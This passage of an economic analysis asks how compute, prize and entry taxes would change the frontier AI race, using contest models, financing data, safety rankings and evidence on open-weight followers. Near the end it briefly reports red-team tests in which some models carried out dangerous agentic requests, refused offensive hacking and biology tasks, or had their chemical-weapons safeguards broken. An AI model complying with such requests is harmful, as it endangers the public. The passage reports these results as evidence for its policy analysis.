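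Contracts like these limit how fast companies can respond to a tax. A company that has already agreed to pay for a data centre saves little by leaving it empty, so a tax would mainly affect contracts the company had not yet signed.

### When memory became expensive

The best natural experiment so far is the jump in the price of memory chips in 2026. *Amazon lifts 2026 capex to US$220 billion* (Chen, 2026) reports that Amazon raised its spending plan for the year by about $20 billion and attributed the increase to memory alone. If that is right, Amazon bought everything it had planned in January to buy and paid 10% more for it. A contestant in the model would have kept its spending at $200 billion and bought 9% less.

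Microsoft's case looks similar. In April, Hood forecast $190 billion of capital spending for the year, including roughly $25 billion from higher prices for memory and other components, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). The higher prices raised the forecast by about 15%. Hood said the company remained confident in the return, given stronger signs of demand, TechRadar reported.

Microsoft's forecast later fell twice, but neither drop was a delayed response to the price. The first, to $175 billion, came from an accounting change that moved some leases out of capital spending, according to CFO Dive. Fitzgerald attributes the second, to $170 billion, to late deliveries of capacity from other companies.

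This evidence that developers ignore cost is weaker than it looks. Memory became expensive largely because these same companies wanted so much of it. When demand pushes up a price, prices and purchases rise together, which is little evidence of what buyers would do if a tax raised the price instead. The queue in the chip example would also produce Amazon's pattern. And a company whose shareholders are nervous about its spending has a reason to blame its suppliers.

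A tariff would be a cleaner test, because it raises prices for reasons unrelated to the demand for AI. But when the United States introduced broad tariffs in April 2025, it exempted chips from the start and computers, including servers, nine days later. Data centre construction continued to boom despite heavy tariffs on steel, aluminium and copper, but this shows little because those metals are a small part of the cost of a building full of AI chips.

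### Research budgets and tax credits

Economists have better evidence on research in general, because many governments subsidize it through the tax system and sometimes change the subsidy. Bloom, Griffith and Van Reenen (2002), in *Do R&D Tax Credits Work?*, studied nine rich countries from 1979 to 1997. When the after-tax cost of research fell by 10%, research rose by just over 1% in the short run and by just under 10% in the long run.

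The long-run figure is close to the contest model's prediction, because developers in the model spend the same amount and buy less when the price rises. The short-run figure is a tenth as large. If AI developers behaved like the average firm in this study, a 10% tax would hardly change their research in its first year but would eventually cut it by nearly a tenth. Developers replace their models every few months, so the larger cut may come too late.

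AI developers are not average firms, and the changes in cost were mostly modest. Firms may also relabel other work as research when the credit rises, which makes them look more responsive than they are.

The scarcity problem applies to researchers as well as chips. Austan Goolsbee (1998), in *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?*, found that government spending on research raised scientists' wages considerably, because the supply of scientists responds slowly. Goolsbee calculated that ignoring this wage increase could make research policy look 30 to 50% more effective than it was. By the same logic, a tax on researchers' pay would come partly out of their wages and leave most of them at work.

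### Other people's money

With M equal to V, each of the four developers in the contest spends $375 billion for a one in four chance at $1,000 billion. That chance is worth $250 billion, so each developer expects to lose $125 billion in money. A founder who cares enough about the prestige of winning might accept that loss, but a bondholder gets none of the prestige.

If the developers need outside money, and investors supply it only while they expect to break even, total spending stops at the size of the money prize, which is $1,000 billion, or $250 billion per developer. A 20% prize tax cuts the amount investors can recover to $800 billion, so they supply only that much. The table shows how each tax changes real effort.

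| Tax | Only money at stake | V and M equal, own money | V and M equal, investors must break even |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% on the prize | −20% | −10% | −20% |
| 25% on effort | −20% | −20% | −20% |
| 20% on profits, losses fully relieved | 0 | +12.5% | 0 |

A prize tax therefore regains its full effect when developers depend on investors who care only about money. A tax is thus most likely to influence developers through their financing, and they were becoming more dependent on it in 2026.

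Free cash flow, the cash a company has left from its operations after capital spending, was negative in the third quarter at all but Microsoft of the five companies in Quiroz-Gutierrez's count. Meta's had already fallen to $784 million in the second quarter, even as the company raised the bottom of its spending forecast to $130 billion, according to *Meta earnings series 2/2* (Li, 2026). A 10% tax on that spending would cost Meta $13 billion a year, and it would have to borrow nearly all of that or cut something else.

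Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026) reports a Bank of England estimate that the largest cloud companies were on course to issue more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds in 2026, more than double the previous year's amount. The Bank estimated that these bonds made up about 8% of all bonds being issued that year by companies with good credit ratings, and that the cloud companies' debts and off-balance-sheet commitments together exceeded $4 trillion. It expected AI companies to need still more financing in 2027.

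Higher interest rates alone would do little to slow the companies. One extra percentage point on $305 billion of bonds costs about $3 billion a year, which is small compared with $828 billion of spending. The companies would slow down if investors refused to lend at all, but in 2026 investors were still lending freely.

A developer could also get around investors through circular financing, in which, for example, a chip maker invests in a developer that then buys its chips. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) calls AI financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque". A chip maker with a large margin could cover a customer's tax this way to keep the sale. The supplier would again absorb the tax, without changing the listed price of its chips.

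### Overspending or falling behind

Executives at Google and Meta have said they see more risk in underinvesting in AI than in overinvesting. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, told investors in July 2024 that the risk of underinvesting was dramatically greater. In September 2025, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta said that misspending a couple of hundred billion dollars would be very unfortunate, but that the risk on the other side was higher. Meta's finance chief, Susan Li, said in October 2026 that the company expected "to continue investing aggressively", according to Stanciuc.

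These statements suggest a large prize, whether in V or M. They don't show that developers ignore prices, because in the contest a larger prize raises spending without changing the percentage response to an effort tax. Some also have less to do with racing than they seem to. When Hood said in October 2025, "We know we're behind. We do need to spend", Microsoft was short of capacity for customers who were ready to pay (Directions on Microsoft, 2025).

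Shareholders press developers both to limit AI spending and to keep up with rivals. After Alphabet reported a record quarterly profit and raised its 2026 spending forecast by $15 billion, its shares fell by more than 7%, according to The Daily Upside's *Meta, Microsoft and Amazon Test Limits of Investor Appetite for AI Spending*. But Microsoft's shares had lost 21% by late July over fears that it was falling behind despite its spending, Fortune (2026) reported. Shareholders' power also varies by company. Zuckerberg controls most of Meta's votes, so outside shareholders can sell their shares but can't overrule the spending plan.

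### Mission, prestige and national security

The choice between a prize tax and an effort tax depends heavily on the size of M, which is very hard to observe. M cannot be inferred from developers' spending, because the money they expect to earn could explain all of it. Five equal contestants together spend four-fifths of the total stake, so a stake of a little over $1,000 billion would explain even the whole $828 billion. Anyone who expects AGI to earn even a small fraction of the $30 trillion a year that Graylin mentioned needs no other motive to spend at the present rate.

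If Graylin is right that the prize is an illusion, the developers are too optimistic, which is different from having a large M. A developer that overestimates V still expects a prize tax to take a share of the prize it imagines, so the tax discourages it at full strength.

Only the gap between winning and losing drives spending, so a sense of mission does not always add to M. A developer that wants AGI built safely by anyone has a smaller gap than one that trusts only itself to do so. OpenAI's 2018 promise to help a safety-conscious rival would have narrowed the gap if anyone had expected OpenAI to keep it. Prestige almost always widens the gap, because coming second brings little of it.

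The case for a large M is strongest for national security, where the stake belongs mainly to governments. A government can give developers a financial stake too, through contracts and subsidies, and the same government may be levying the tax.

### Taxing with one hand and subsidizing with the other

A subsidy can cancel an effort tax exactly. A 25% tax raises the cost of $100 of compute to $125, and a 20% credit on the total brings it back to $100. The United States already subsidizes what a compute tax would cover. More than 30 states exempt data centre equipment from sales tax, and federal law lets companies deduct the cost of chips and research immediately. The tariff exemptions of April 2025 show how quickly Washington can protect the industry from a general tax. Given this record, a federal compute tax with no offsetting benefit seems unlikely unless attitudes change a lot.

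An offset does not have to undo the tax, though. In the contest where only money is at stake, the 25% effort tax raises $150 billion from four developers. If the government returns the money in proportion to each developer's compute purchases, a developer that buys more gets all of the extra tax back, and effort returns to $187.5 billion each. If the government instead pays each developer $37.5 billion regardless of what it buys, effort stays at $150 billion each, and the developers as a group pay no net tax. They are better off than without the tax because each wins as often as before and spends $37.5 billion less.

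## Whether a tax shifts the lead to less cautious developers

A tax leaves the order of the race alone only if every developer pays it and responds to it in the same way. Otherwise it also changes who is likely to win, and a slower race could become more dangerous if the careful developers slow down most. A tax can help a careless developer in three ways:

- The developer may not have to pay, for example because it is in another country.
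- It may care less about money, so a tax takes less of what it is racing for.
- It may spend little on safety, so it pays less than its rivals when the tax covers safety work too.

### A careful firm and a careless one

Suppose two firms, A and B, compete in Tullock's contest, but winning is worth a to firm A and b to firm B. If they spend x and y, the earlier condition for the best spending becomes:

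a × y/(x + y)² = 1

b × x/(x + y)² = 1

Dividing one equation by the other gives x/y = a/b. The firms spend in proportion to what winning is worth to them, so A's chance of winning is a/(a + b). Their total spending is ab/(a + b).

Suppose winning is worth $1,000 billion to each firm. A's stake is entirely monetary, while half of B's is non-monetary. A is also more careful, so the risk of disaster is 5% if A wins and 20% if B wins. As before, a 25% tax on effort works like a 20% cut in the stake. The table gives stakes and effort in billions of dollars.

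| Tax | A's stake after tax | B's stake after tax | Total effort | A's chance of winning | Average risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 1,000 | 500 | 50% | 12.5% |
| 40% on the prize | 600 | 800 | 343 | 43% | 13.6% |
| 25% on effort, only A pays | 800 | 1,000 | 444 | 44% | 13.3% |
| 25% on effort, both pay | 800 | 800 | 400 | 50% | 12.5% |

The prize tax takes $400 billion from A's stake but only $200 billion from B's, so it slows both firms and moves the odds towards B. An effort tax that only A pays also moves the odds towards B, but slows the race much less. When both firms pay the effort tax, the odds stay even, because B's extra motives don't make its compute cheaper. An effort tax of about 46% on both firms would slow the race as much as the prize tax, without shifting the lead.

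If A were the firm with the mission and B wanted only money, the prize tax would raise A's chance to 57% and cut the average risk to 11.4%. The effect of a prize tax therefore depends on whether the careful developers are the ones who care least about money, which a government can't observe. Developers that talk most about safety also talk a lot about their mission, which favours the tax, but national advantage may motivate careful and careless developers alike.

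B may also start behind. If winning is worth only $500 billion to B, A has a 67% chance of winning without a tax. A 25% effort tax on A alone cuts that to 62%, and B's effort rises from $111 billion to $118 billion because its chances have improved.

### When the tax covers safety work

Suppose A spends 25 cents on safety for every dollar it spends on performance, and B spends 5 cents. Each dollar of performance spending then costs A $1.25 in total and B $1.05, so if their stakes are equal, A has a 45.7% chance of winning. A 25% tax on all this spending adds more to A's cost than to B's, but it multiplies both by 1.25, so A's chance of winning stays the same.

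The odds change if the tax falls more heavily on safety work than on other work. Suppose half of performance spending goes to things a compute tax doesn't cover, such as salaries and data, while safety spending is all compute. A 25% compute tax then lowers A's chance to 45.2%. If the government exempts safety compute, A's chance rises to 46.1% instead.

These shifts are under half a percentage point, and 25 cents on the dollar is a high assumption given that Anthropic estimated its safety work at 6% of its research and development compute. A broad tax base is therefore the weakest of the three ways a tax could shift the lead. The better reason to exempt safety work is still that taxing it can make every developer less careful.

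### How much slowing would make up for the shift

A slower race gives safety researchers more time, which could lower the risk no matter which firm wins. In the example, the 40% prize tax does no net harm if the slower pace cuts each firm's risk by about 8%, from 5% to 4.6% for A and from 20% to 18.4% for B. That is only about a quarter of the 31% by which the tax cuts total effort.

The effort tax that B escapes cuts total effort by only 11%, and each risk would have to fall by 6% for the tax to break even, which is more than half as fast as effort falls. This tax therefore offers a worse trade-off than the prize tax, even though it shifts the odds slightly less.

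By shifting the odds, the prize tax can raise the average risk by at most a seventh, which happens if A's system is perfectly safe. A 12.5% cut in B's risk would cancel that increase. But this assumes that A stays as careful as before. If A responds to its worse odds by taking less care, and its risk doubles to 10%, the average risk rises to 15.7%.

The example also assumes that only the winner can cause a disaster. If either firm's system can cause one regardless of who wins, the chance of at least one disaster is 24%, and shifting the lead does not change that. The risk then depends on how each firm behaves, especially B. The prize tax cuts B's effort from $250 billion to $196 billion, while the effort tax on A alone lowers it only to $247 billion.

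### Unequal developers in the race model

In the race model with performance and safety compute, developers change how careful they are as their chances of winning change. Jensen and colleagues used this model to study subsidies to one of two unequal developers. Their results apply directly to taxes, because taxing only the leader is the same as starting from a higher compute price and subsidizing only the follower. If compute costs $1 a unit and only the leader pays a 100% tax, the leader pays $2 and the follower $1, as if compute cost $2 and the follower got it at half price.

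The earlier pair of identical developers with θ = 1 each have a 90% chance of avoiding a disaster. If the price doubles for one of them, its chance of winning falls from 50% to 42%. It cuts corners to keep up, and its chance of avoiding a disaster falls to 89.5%. Its rival is under less pressure and improves to 90.6%, so the two changes almost cancel.

The changes can be larger when one developer has a big advantage. Jensen and colleagues found that a large enough subsidy to a single developer can bring the probability of disaster as close to zero as desired, as long as a disaster would leave the developers worse off. The rival becomes practically unable to compete, so the subsidized developer can concentrate on safety. A smaller subsidy can make disaster more likely.

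By the same logic, a tax so heavy that one of two developers gives up should make the survivor safer, even if the survivor is the careless one. I am wary of this conclusion because Jensen and colleagues note that their result isn't strictly true if developers want advanced AI sooner for its own sake, and because a lone firm still ran an 11.6% risk in the earlier toy race, where developers lose by waiting.

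In another of their cases, which looks more like the real coverage problem, one developer gets more performance from the same compute, as a leader with better methods would. If only the winner can cause a disaster, subsidizing the leader is better than subsidizing the follower whenever θ is above −1, which is true in almost every plausible case. Under those conditions, a tax on only the leader is worse than a tax on only the follower.

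If any developer can cause a disaster, whether it is worse to tax only the leader or only the follower depends on θ, the safety–performance tradeoff. When θ is high, narrowing the gap between the two developers makes both cut corners on safety, so taxing only the leader is again worse. When θ is low, the main danger is that the follower falls further behind and skimps on safety to catch up, so taxing only the follower is worse.

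Jensen and colleagues mainly define a cautious developer as one that believes safety is hard to achieve. If its rival thinks safety is trivially easy and only the winner can cause a disaster, subsidizing the cautious developer is better. If their beliefs are closer together, subsidizing the less cautious developer can be safer.

Corrective taxes often favour the less cautious developer too when caution is defined as expecting to lose more in a disaster. The less cautious developer gives up more safety to keep up with its rival, so a subsidy that relieves the competitive pressure improves its behaviour more.

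A tax that misses a reckless developer probably raises the risk, but a tax that misses a slightly less careful one might lower it. Taxing only the slightly less careful developer could make it more desperate. These results don't show how much less careful the untaxed developer must be for the tax to raise the risk.

### How far behind the followers are

The followers most likely to escape an American or European tax are the Chinese companies that publish their models' weights. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured how far they trail the leaders by taking an open-weight model's score on an index of general ability and finding the first day a publicly available closed model reached that score.

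On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was 93 days behind. The best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Kimi had been only 64 days behind when its weights came out a month earlier, because the figure grows by a day each day until the next release. Raschka adds that the labs may have reached the same scores earlier with private models.

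Other researchers estimated longer lags. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists several of Epoch's estimates. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests models' hacking skills, published *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* *How far behind are open models?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, combines 17 benchmarks, eight of which have private questions.

| Source | What it measured | Lag of the best open-weight models |
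|---|---|---|
| Raschka | General ability, December 2026 | 3 months |
| Epoch AI | General ability, average for January to May 2026 | 4 months |
| Epoch AI | Cybersecurity, October 2026 | 6–7 months |
| AISI | Cybersecurity, 2026 | 4–7 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Public benchmarks | 4–6 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Private benchmarks | 8–10 months |

The difference between scores on public and private benchmarks suggests that some open-weight models do well partly because their developers trained for the public tests. The lag in the abilities that matter for a race is probably closer to the longer estimates, though the benchmarks don't measure those abilities directly.

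The more a tax slows the leaders, the sooner they would lose such a lead. Suppose leaders progress a fifth more slowly and followers don't slow at all. The leaders lose a month of their lead every five months, so a three-month lead lasts 15 months and a nine-month lead lasts almost four years. If the leaders progress only a tenth more slowly, the three-month lead lasts two and a half years. Followers would catch up faster if the tax also freed up scarce chips for them.

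Customers can switch to a competing developer before it takes the lead. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison 2026) reports that the firm Artificial Analysis gave Kimi a score of 55 for general ability, against 58 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, and that Kimi cost half as much. Some of Opus's customers would presumably leave if a tax raised its price. But customers who already pay double for a small advantage are not very sensitive to price, so a modest tax may not move many of them.

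### Which developers are more careful

The example used risks of 5% and 20%, but nobody has measured real developers' risks. The closest thing to a ranking is the *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks. Seven experts, including Robert Trager, a co-author of Jensen and colleagues' race model, graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using evidence up to 3 June 2026. Scores run from 0 to 4.3.

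| Developer | Home country | Overall score | Grade for existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | United States | 2.66 | D+ |
| OpenAI | United States | 2.28 | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | United States | 2.01 | D |
| Meta | United States | 1.32 | F |
| Z.ai | China | 0.88 | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | China | 0.87 | F |
| xAI | United States | 0.65 | F |
| DeepSeek | China | 0.47 | F |
| Mistral | France | 0.33 | F |

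The five American developers average 1.78 and the other four average 0.64, so a tax that only American developers paid would tend to favour companies with lower scores. However, one American developer, xAI, scored below two of the Chinese companies.

The index is only a rough guide to the risk of disaster. Ten of its indicators concern sharing information, so a secretive company could be more careful than its score suggests. Only four concern existential safety, where even the leaders got a D or D+. The panel also left out Moonshot, the follower whose model is closest to the leaders'.

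The Future of Life Institute also reports that Google DeepMind and Meta, like Anthropic and OpenAI, have weakened or dropped promises to pause unilaterally. The careful firm in the example might likewise become less careful if a tax shrank its lead.

Tests of the models themselves give a different picture. 凤凰网's *首份AI智能体安全榜出炉* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes a test in which the evaluation company Arena gave 735 dangerous requests from real conversations to 15 open-weight models working as agents. The models carried out about 15% of the requests on average, but the rate was 3.6% for Inkling 2 Small, from the American company Thinking Machines, 8.4% for Kimi K3.1 Pro and 44.2% for MiniMax's M3.1 Flash. So Kimi, the follower closest to the frontier, was the second most cautious of the 15 in this test, and followers differed widely. Arena had not yet tested closed models in the same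 way.

Another follower, Z.ai, did worse in a different test. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that the nonprofit SaferAI gave Z.ai's GLM-5.2 tasks in offensive hacking and dual-use biology, and that the model refused none of them. Yet Z.ai has the highest score of any non-American company in the safety index. Company policies evidently don't always match model behaviour, and a government worried about misuse should probably give more weight to behaviour.

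The leaders differ from one another too. The security company Gray Swan tests how often a single attempt breaks a model's safeguards against helping with chemical weapons. On its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, the rate in November 2026 was 1.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Neon. A prize tax that covered both companies could still change their relative odds of leading, because Google has other businesses and OpenAI depends on outside investors.

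A refusal rate is weak evidence of whether a developer would lose control of a much more powerful system, which is the risk in the race models. The evidence supports a worry that developers the tax doesn't cover are less careful on average, but it doesn't show that they are reckless enough for Jensen and colleagues' intuitive result to apply.

### If followers learn from the leaders

If the followers progress mainly by copying the leaders, they may be unable to take the lead, and a tax on the leaders alone would slow everyone. Three American security agencies, the NSA, CISA, and FBI, made a strong version of the claim about copying in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). Distillation means training one model on another's answers.

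The agencies allege that six Chinese companies, including Moonshot, DeepSeek and Z.ai, extracted billions of tokens from American models, and that this extraction is the core of their development strategy. They say that Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3, and that distillation makes development significantly faster and cheaper. They also say that DeepSeek's quoted cost of $5.6 million for training a model is misleading because it leaves out the cost of the extracted data.

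The autumn of 2026 offered a rough test of whether Chinese AI companies depended on copying American models. After American labs strengthened their defences against distillation, Chinese companies went about two months without a flagship release, which some people took as proof that they did. Then Moonshot launched Kimi K3.1 Pro in late October.

The commentator 佘 (2026), in *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？*, called K3.1 Pro the most direct counterexample to the idea that Chinese models rely entirely on distillation, and noted that Moonshot credits the earlier K3 to its own architectural innovations. 佘 openly sides with the Chinese companies, and Moonshot could have trained K3.1 Pro on answers it had collected before the defences improved. Still, Raschka found that K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind the leaders when its weights came out, compared with 95 for K3. If the defences had cut off something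 essential, the gap should have grown.

Followers probably depend on the leaders for part of their speed, and even partial dependence helps the case for a tax. Suppose half of a follower's speed comes from the leaders' advances. If the leaders slow by a fifth, the follower slows by a tenth, and a three-month lead lasts 30 months instead of the 15 months it would if the follower didn't slow. If all of the follower's speed comes from the leaders, it never catches up. Distillation can help a follower catch up with the leaders but not pass them, because there is then nothing left to copy. A follower needs its own research and enough chips to pull ahead, and 佘 concedes that Chinese companies are short of both compute and money.

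A follower can contribute to misuse without taking the lead. If an open-weight model with weak safeguards gains each new ability a few months after the leaders, a tax that delays the leaders also delays when anyone can download a model with that ability. The delay is smaller if the follower could have developed the ability by itself.

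## Taxes as entry barriers, and whether fewer developers are safer

A tax can also change how many developers there are. The leading AI companies have already paid for their research, data centres and reputations, while a newcomer still has to pay for them. A tax might therefore keep newcomers out and leave the leaders with fewer rivals. This could be a drawback or a safety benefit, depending on how competition affects safety.

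### A tax that keeps a rival out

Schoonbeek and de Vries model a market with one established firm and one possible entrant, whose identical products pollute. The government first sets a tax per unit of emissions at the rate that maximizes total welfare. The entrant then decides whether to pay a fixed cost to set up. If it enters, the two firms compete by choosing how much to produce (Cournot competition). Otherwise, the established firm has a monopoly.

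In their example, the price is 10 − 2Q, where Q is total output. Production costs nothing, each unit of output causes three units of emissions, and the entrant must pay 2 to set up. With a tax of τ per unit of emissions, the entrant would earn (10 − 3τ)²/18 before paying its set-up cost. These earnings fall to 2 at a tax of 1.33, so a tax at or above that level keeps the entrant out.

The government therefore chooses between the best tax for two firms, which is fairly low, and a jump to 1.33.

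| Damage per unit of emissions | Welfare with two firms | Welfare with one firm | Tax the government picks | Incumbent's profit with a rival | Incumbent's profit alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.30 | 7.30 | 6.90 | 0.28 | 4.65 | 4.50 |
| 1.35 | 6.85 | 6.67 | 0.36 | 4.43 | 4.50 |
| 1.40 | 6.41 | 6.45 | 1.33 | 4.21 | 4.50 |

At a damage of 1.35, the incumbent would like the high tax but the government prefers two firms. At 1.40, the government also prefers the high tax. It sets a tax of 1.33 and the entrant stays out, although the best tax with two firms would be only 0.43.

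Total welfare barely changes at the switch, but buyers lose heavily. The price rises from 4.20 to 7.00, output falls from 2.9 units to 1.5, and consumer surplus drops from 8.41 to 2.25. Pollution damage falls from 12.18 to 6.30, which offsets most of the buyers' loss.

The incumbent prefers the high tax to the low one, but it would prefer the high tax to no tax only if the entrant's set-up cost were more than about 2.5. With no tax, it would earn 5.56 even with a rival in the market. If the set-up cost is 3, a tax of 0.88 is enough to keep the rival out, and the incumbent earns 6.75. Incumbents therefore have the most to gain from a tax that keeps rivals out when entry is already expensive, as it is in frontier AI.

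The case for a deliberate monopoly also depends on the government having only one tool. In the example, a flat fee of 3.6 with no emissions tax would keep the entrant out too. The incumbent would sell 2.5 units, and welfare would be 8.25, far above either figure in the last row. The government also has to know the damage to within a few per cent to choose correctly between the two taxes, but estimates of the damage from AI differ by a factor of a hundred or more.

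### Which taxes shut newcomers out

Suppose an established developer spends $10 billion a year on compute and has $20 billion of revenue, while a newcomer spends $200 million and has no revenue yet. The table shows each developer's first-year bill under four taxes, as a share of its compute spending.

| Tax | Established developer | Newcomer |
|---|---|---|
| Flat fee of $100 million per developer | 1% | 50% |
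| 10% on all compute | 10% | 10% |
| 10% on compute above $1 billion | 9% | 0 |
| 10% on revenue | 20% | 0 |

A flat fee is the most effective barrier to entry. Any requirement that costs about the same for developers of every size, such as an audit or a standard set of safety tests, has a similar effect.

The tax on all compute burdens newcomers more than established developers. An established developer can pay it out of revenue, while a newcomer has to use investors' money, possibly years before its first sale. If those investors want a 30% annual return, the newcomer must eventually earn $2.20 to cover each dollar of tax due three years before it has any revenue. A company that can borrow at 5% would need only $1.16. The established developer may also be able to deduct the tax from other profits immediately.

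If a tax took 10% of a developer's entire compute spending once that spending passed $1 billion, the first dollar over the threshold would cost the developer $100 million. Developers would stop just short of the threshold or split their training between affiliated companies. Exempting the first $1 billion for everyone avoids the jump. But a threshold that spares start-ups may also spare followers that train cheaply or copy the leaders, and some of those followers are less careful. A government therefore can't fully protect newcomers and also stop the tax from helping such followers take the lead.

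A launch fee that matches each model's expected damage is less of a barrier to entry than a flat fee, because a newcomer whose first models are weak would owe very little. It would owe large fees only as it approached the frontier.

### Raising rivals' costs

A firm can profit from a rule that raises its own costs if the rule raises its rivals' costs more. Salop and Scheffman (1986), in *Cost-Raising Strategies*, compare this with predatory pricing, where a firm sells at a loss to drive others out. Raising rivals' costs doesn't require large financial reserves, and it can be profitable even if the rivals survive, because they cut output and the price rises. They list lobbying for regulation as one method. The American antitrust case *Pennington* involved an allegation that a large coal producer had encouraged the miners' union to push up wages for the whole industry.

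A firm profits from a rule if the rule raises the market price by more than it raises the firm's own average cost, according to *A Bidding Analysis of Special Interest Regulation* (Salop, Scheffman and Schwartz, 1984).

In the earlier market with a cost of $20 a unit, two Cournot firms earn $711 each. Here is what three different burdens do to the leader:

- A safety rule costs the leader $1 a unit and its rival $10. The price rises by $3.67, and the leader's profit rises to $860.
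- A tax of $10 a unit falls on both. The price rises by only $6.67, and the leader's profit drops to $544.
- A flat fee of $500 falls on both, and the rival has not yet paid its own $300 set-up cost. The rival stays away, and the leader earns $1,100 after paying the fee.

A leading developer that wants to hold off competition should like fixed and uneven burdens and dislike an even tax per unit. Most of the theory is about fixed and uneven burdens. Hviid and Olczak, in *Raising rivals fixed costs*, point out that economists have traditionally concentrated on variable costs, though a fee or a compulsory audit is closer to a fixed cost.

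Many commentators in 2026 suspected AI companies of this strategy. When the news site Axios reported in December that Anthropic and OpenAI were pleading for limits, Political Wire's *AI Giants Beg for New Regulations* (2026) suggested that perhaps they just wanted to protect their position and block new competitors. The suspicion came from both the right and the left. Carney (2026), in *It's not 'regulatory capture' by the AI giants*, a column in the conservative Washington Examiner, argued that the companies don't need to capture the regulators because they write the rules themselves. Noah (2026), in *There’s a Right Way to Regulate AI* in the left-leaning New Republic, wanted regulation but not a version that Anthropic and OpenAI had designed. Open Magazine's *AI Safety or Market Control?* (2026) reported a warning from Joe Lonsdale, a co-founder of the defence software company Palantir,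 that the rules these two companies favour could create an oligopoly. His warning is a bit more persuasive because he is an investor in Anthropic and might well profit from an oligopoly.

None of this is direct evidence of the companies' motives, but Salop and colleagues' test helps to sort their proposals. A limit on how capable a model may be, which OpenAI's leaders proposed in November, would bind the leading companies first and wouldn't affect a follower until it caught up, so it is a poor way to exclude rivals. Compulsory audits and testing fit the suspicion of exclusion much better. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the companies' request for an antitrust exemption a ruse. An exemption wouldn't raise rivals' costs, but it might make it easier for the leaders to collude.

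A rule can serve both the leaders and the public. Salop and colleagues stress that private gain and a real market failure often both explain a regulation. If a rule couldn't raise rivals' costs, the test can rule out excluding them as its purpose, but a rule that could raise their costs may still exist for other reasons.

### Less pressure to cut corners

If a tax does leave fewer developers, the main argument that this is safer comes from the race models, in which adding firms increases risk. A developer also loses less by delaying when it has no competitors to lose customers to.

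However, removing a firm reduces risk more when there are fewer firms to begin with. In the toy race, going from five firms to four lowers the risk of disaster only from 27.8% to 26.8%, while going from two to one lowers it from 21.4% to 11.6%. A tax that only kept out a sixth developer would therefore hardly reduce the risk.

Car inspection in Chile follows the same pattern. Private stations there test cars for emissions and safety, and the government decides by public tender how many firms serve each town and what they may charge. Barahona, Montero and Skorin (2026), in *Competition and Misconduct in Certification Markets*, used over 15 million inspections of older cars and compared results before and after a new competitor entered, which happened in 13 markets. Existing stations became nearly 10 percentage points more likely to pass a car. For the emissions test alone the increase was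 about 5 points from a base of 90%, so the stations rejected only half as many polluting cars as before. Fine-particle pollution in the affected areas rose by about 20%. (Traffic accidents didn't change, perhaps because drivers look after their own brakes.)

Most of this happened when a second station joined the first, and further entrants made little difference. That may explain why American studies find much smaller effects. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) studied 28 million tests at 11,423 facilities in New York State and found that facilities with more competitors were more lenient. But Barahona and colleagues report that one more rival within 0.2 miles raised the pass rate in that study by less than 0.1 points. They argue that New York was already so competitive that another station could do little to make testing more lenient.

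In the New York study, new vehicle-testing facilities were the most lenient. This doesn't show that AI newcomers will also be the most reckless. The state restricted the price of a test, so the facilities couldn't attract customers by charging less, as an AI start-up can. Drivers also want an easy pass, whereas most AI customers want a product that works. The comparison fits better for harms that customers don't notice.

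Capital requirements for banks are a closer match for a flat fee. In the late nineteenth century, founders of an American national bank had to raise a minimum amount of capital, and the minimum doubled in towns with more than 6,000 people. The higher requirement applied only to new banks. *The Effects of Banking Competition on Growth and Financial Stability* (Carlson, Correia and Luck, 2018) compared towns that passed 6,000 people at a census with towns that stayed just below. The version published in 2022 reports that the towns that passed 6,000 gained 0.21 to 0.27 fewer banks over the next decade, and that existing banks there were about 8 percentage points less likely to fail. Existing banks became more cautious even in towns where the number of banks didn't change, so the threat of entry was enough to affect them, probably because a bank with secure profits has more to lose by failing.

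The towns gained stability, but lending there grew by 12 to 15 percentage points less over the decade, and farm output per person was lower.

These results hold up fairly well. *A Comment on “The Effects of Banking Competition”* (Calef, Chzhen and colleagues, 2023) reproduced nearly all of them, but several lost statistical significance when the replicators dropped extreme values. The wider literature on banks is less encouraging for using concentration as a safety policy. *Another Look at “Bank Competition and Financial Stability”* (Bandaranayake, Das and Reed, 2019) pooled 1,360 estimates from 66 studies and found an average effect of competition on stability very close to zero. That average could hide large effects in opposite directions, and Carlson and colleagues have a cleaner design than most of the pooled studies. Still, nobody should expect the small-town result to hold everywhere.

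*Race to the Bottom* (Hill and Stein, 2025) studies races between scientists using the Protein Data Bank, an archive of protein structures with objective measures of quality. Structures with more scientific promise attracted more competing teams, who finished faster and did worse work. The pattern was weaker among scientists whose jobs depended less on publishing first. Hill and Stein estimate the cost of improving the low-quality structures at $1.5 billion to $8.8 billion since 1971.

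This case is the closest of these to an AI race, because the reward goes to whoever finishes first. It also suggests that counting competitors can be misleading. The valuable prize attracted many teams and made them rush, so reducing the reward for being first would probably help more than limiting the number of teams.

### What concentration costs

With fewer sellers, prices are higher and there is more profit to compete for. When four developers share $1,000 billion of profit in the contest model, each spends $187.5 billion. If one leaves, and total profit grows as it does in the Cournot market above, the other three share $1,172 billion and spend $260 billion each. Total spending rises from $750 billion to $781 billion. It falls below the original level only if another developer leaves. The remaining two then spend $694 billion in total, and each spends almost twice as much as each of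 the original four.

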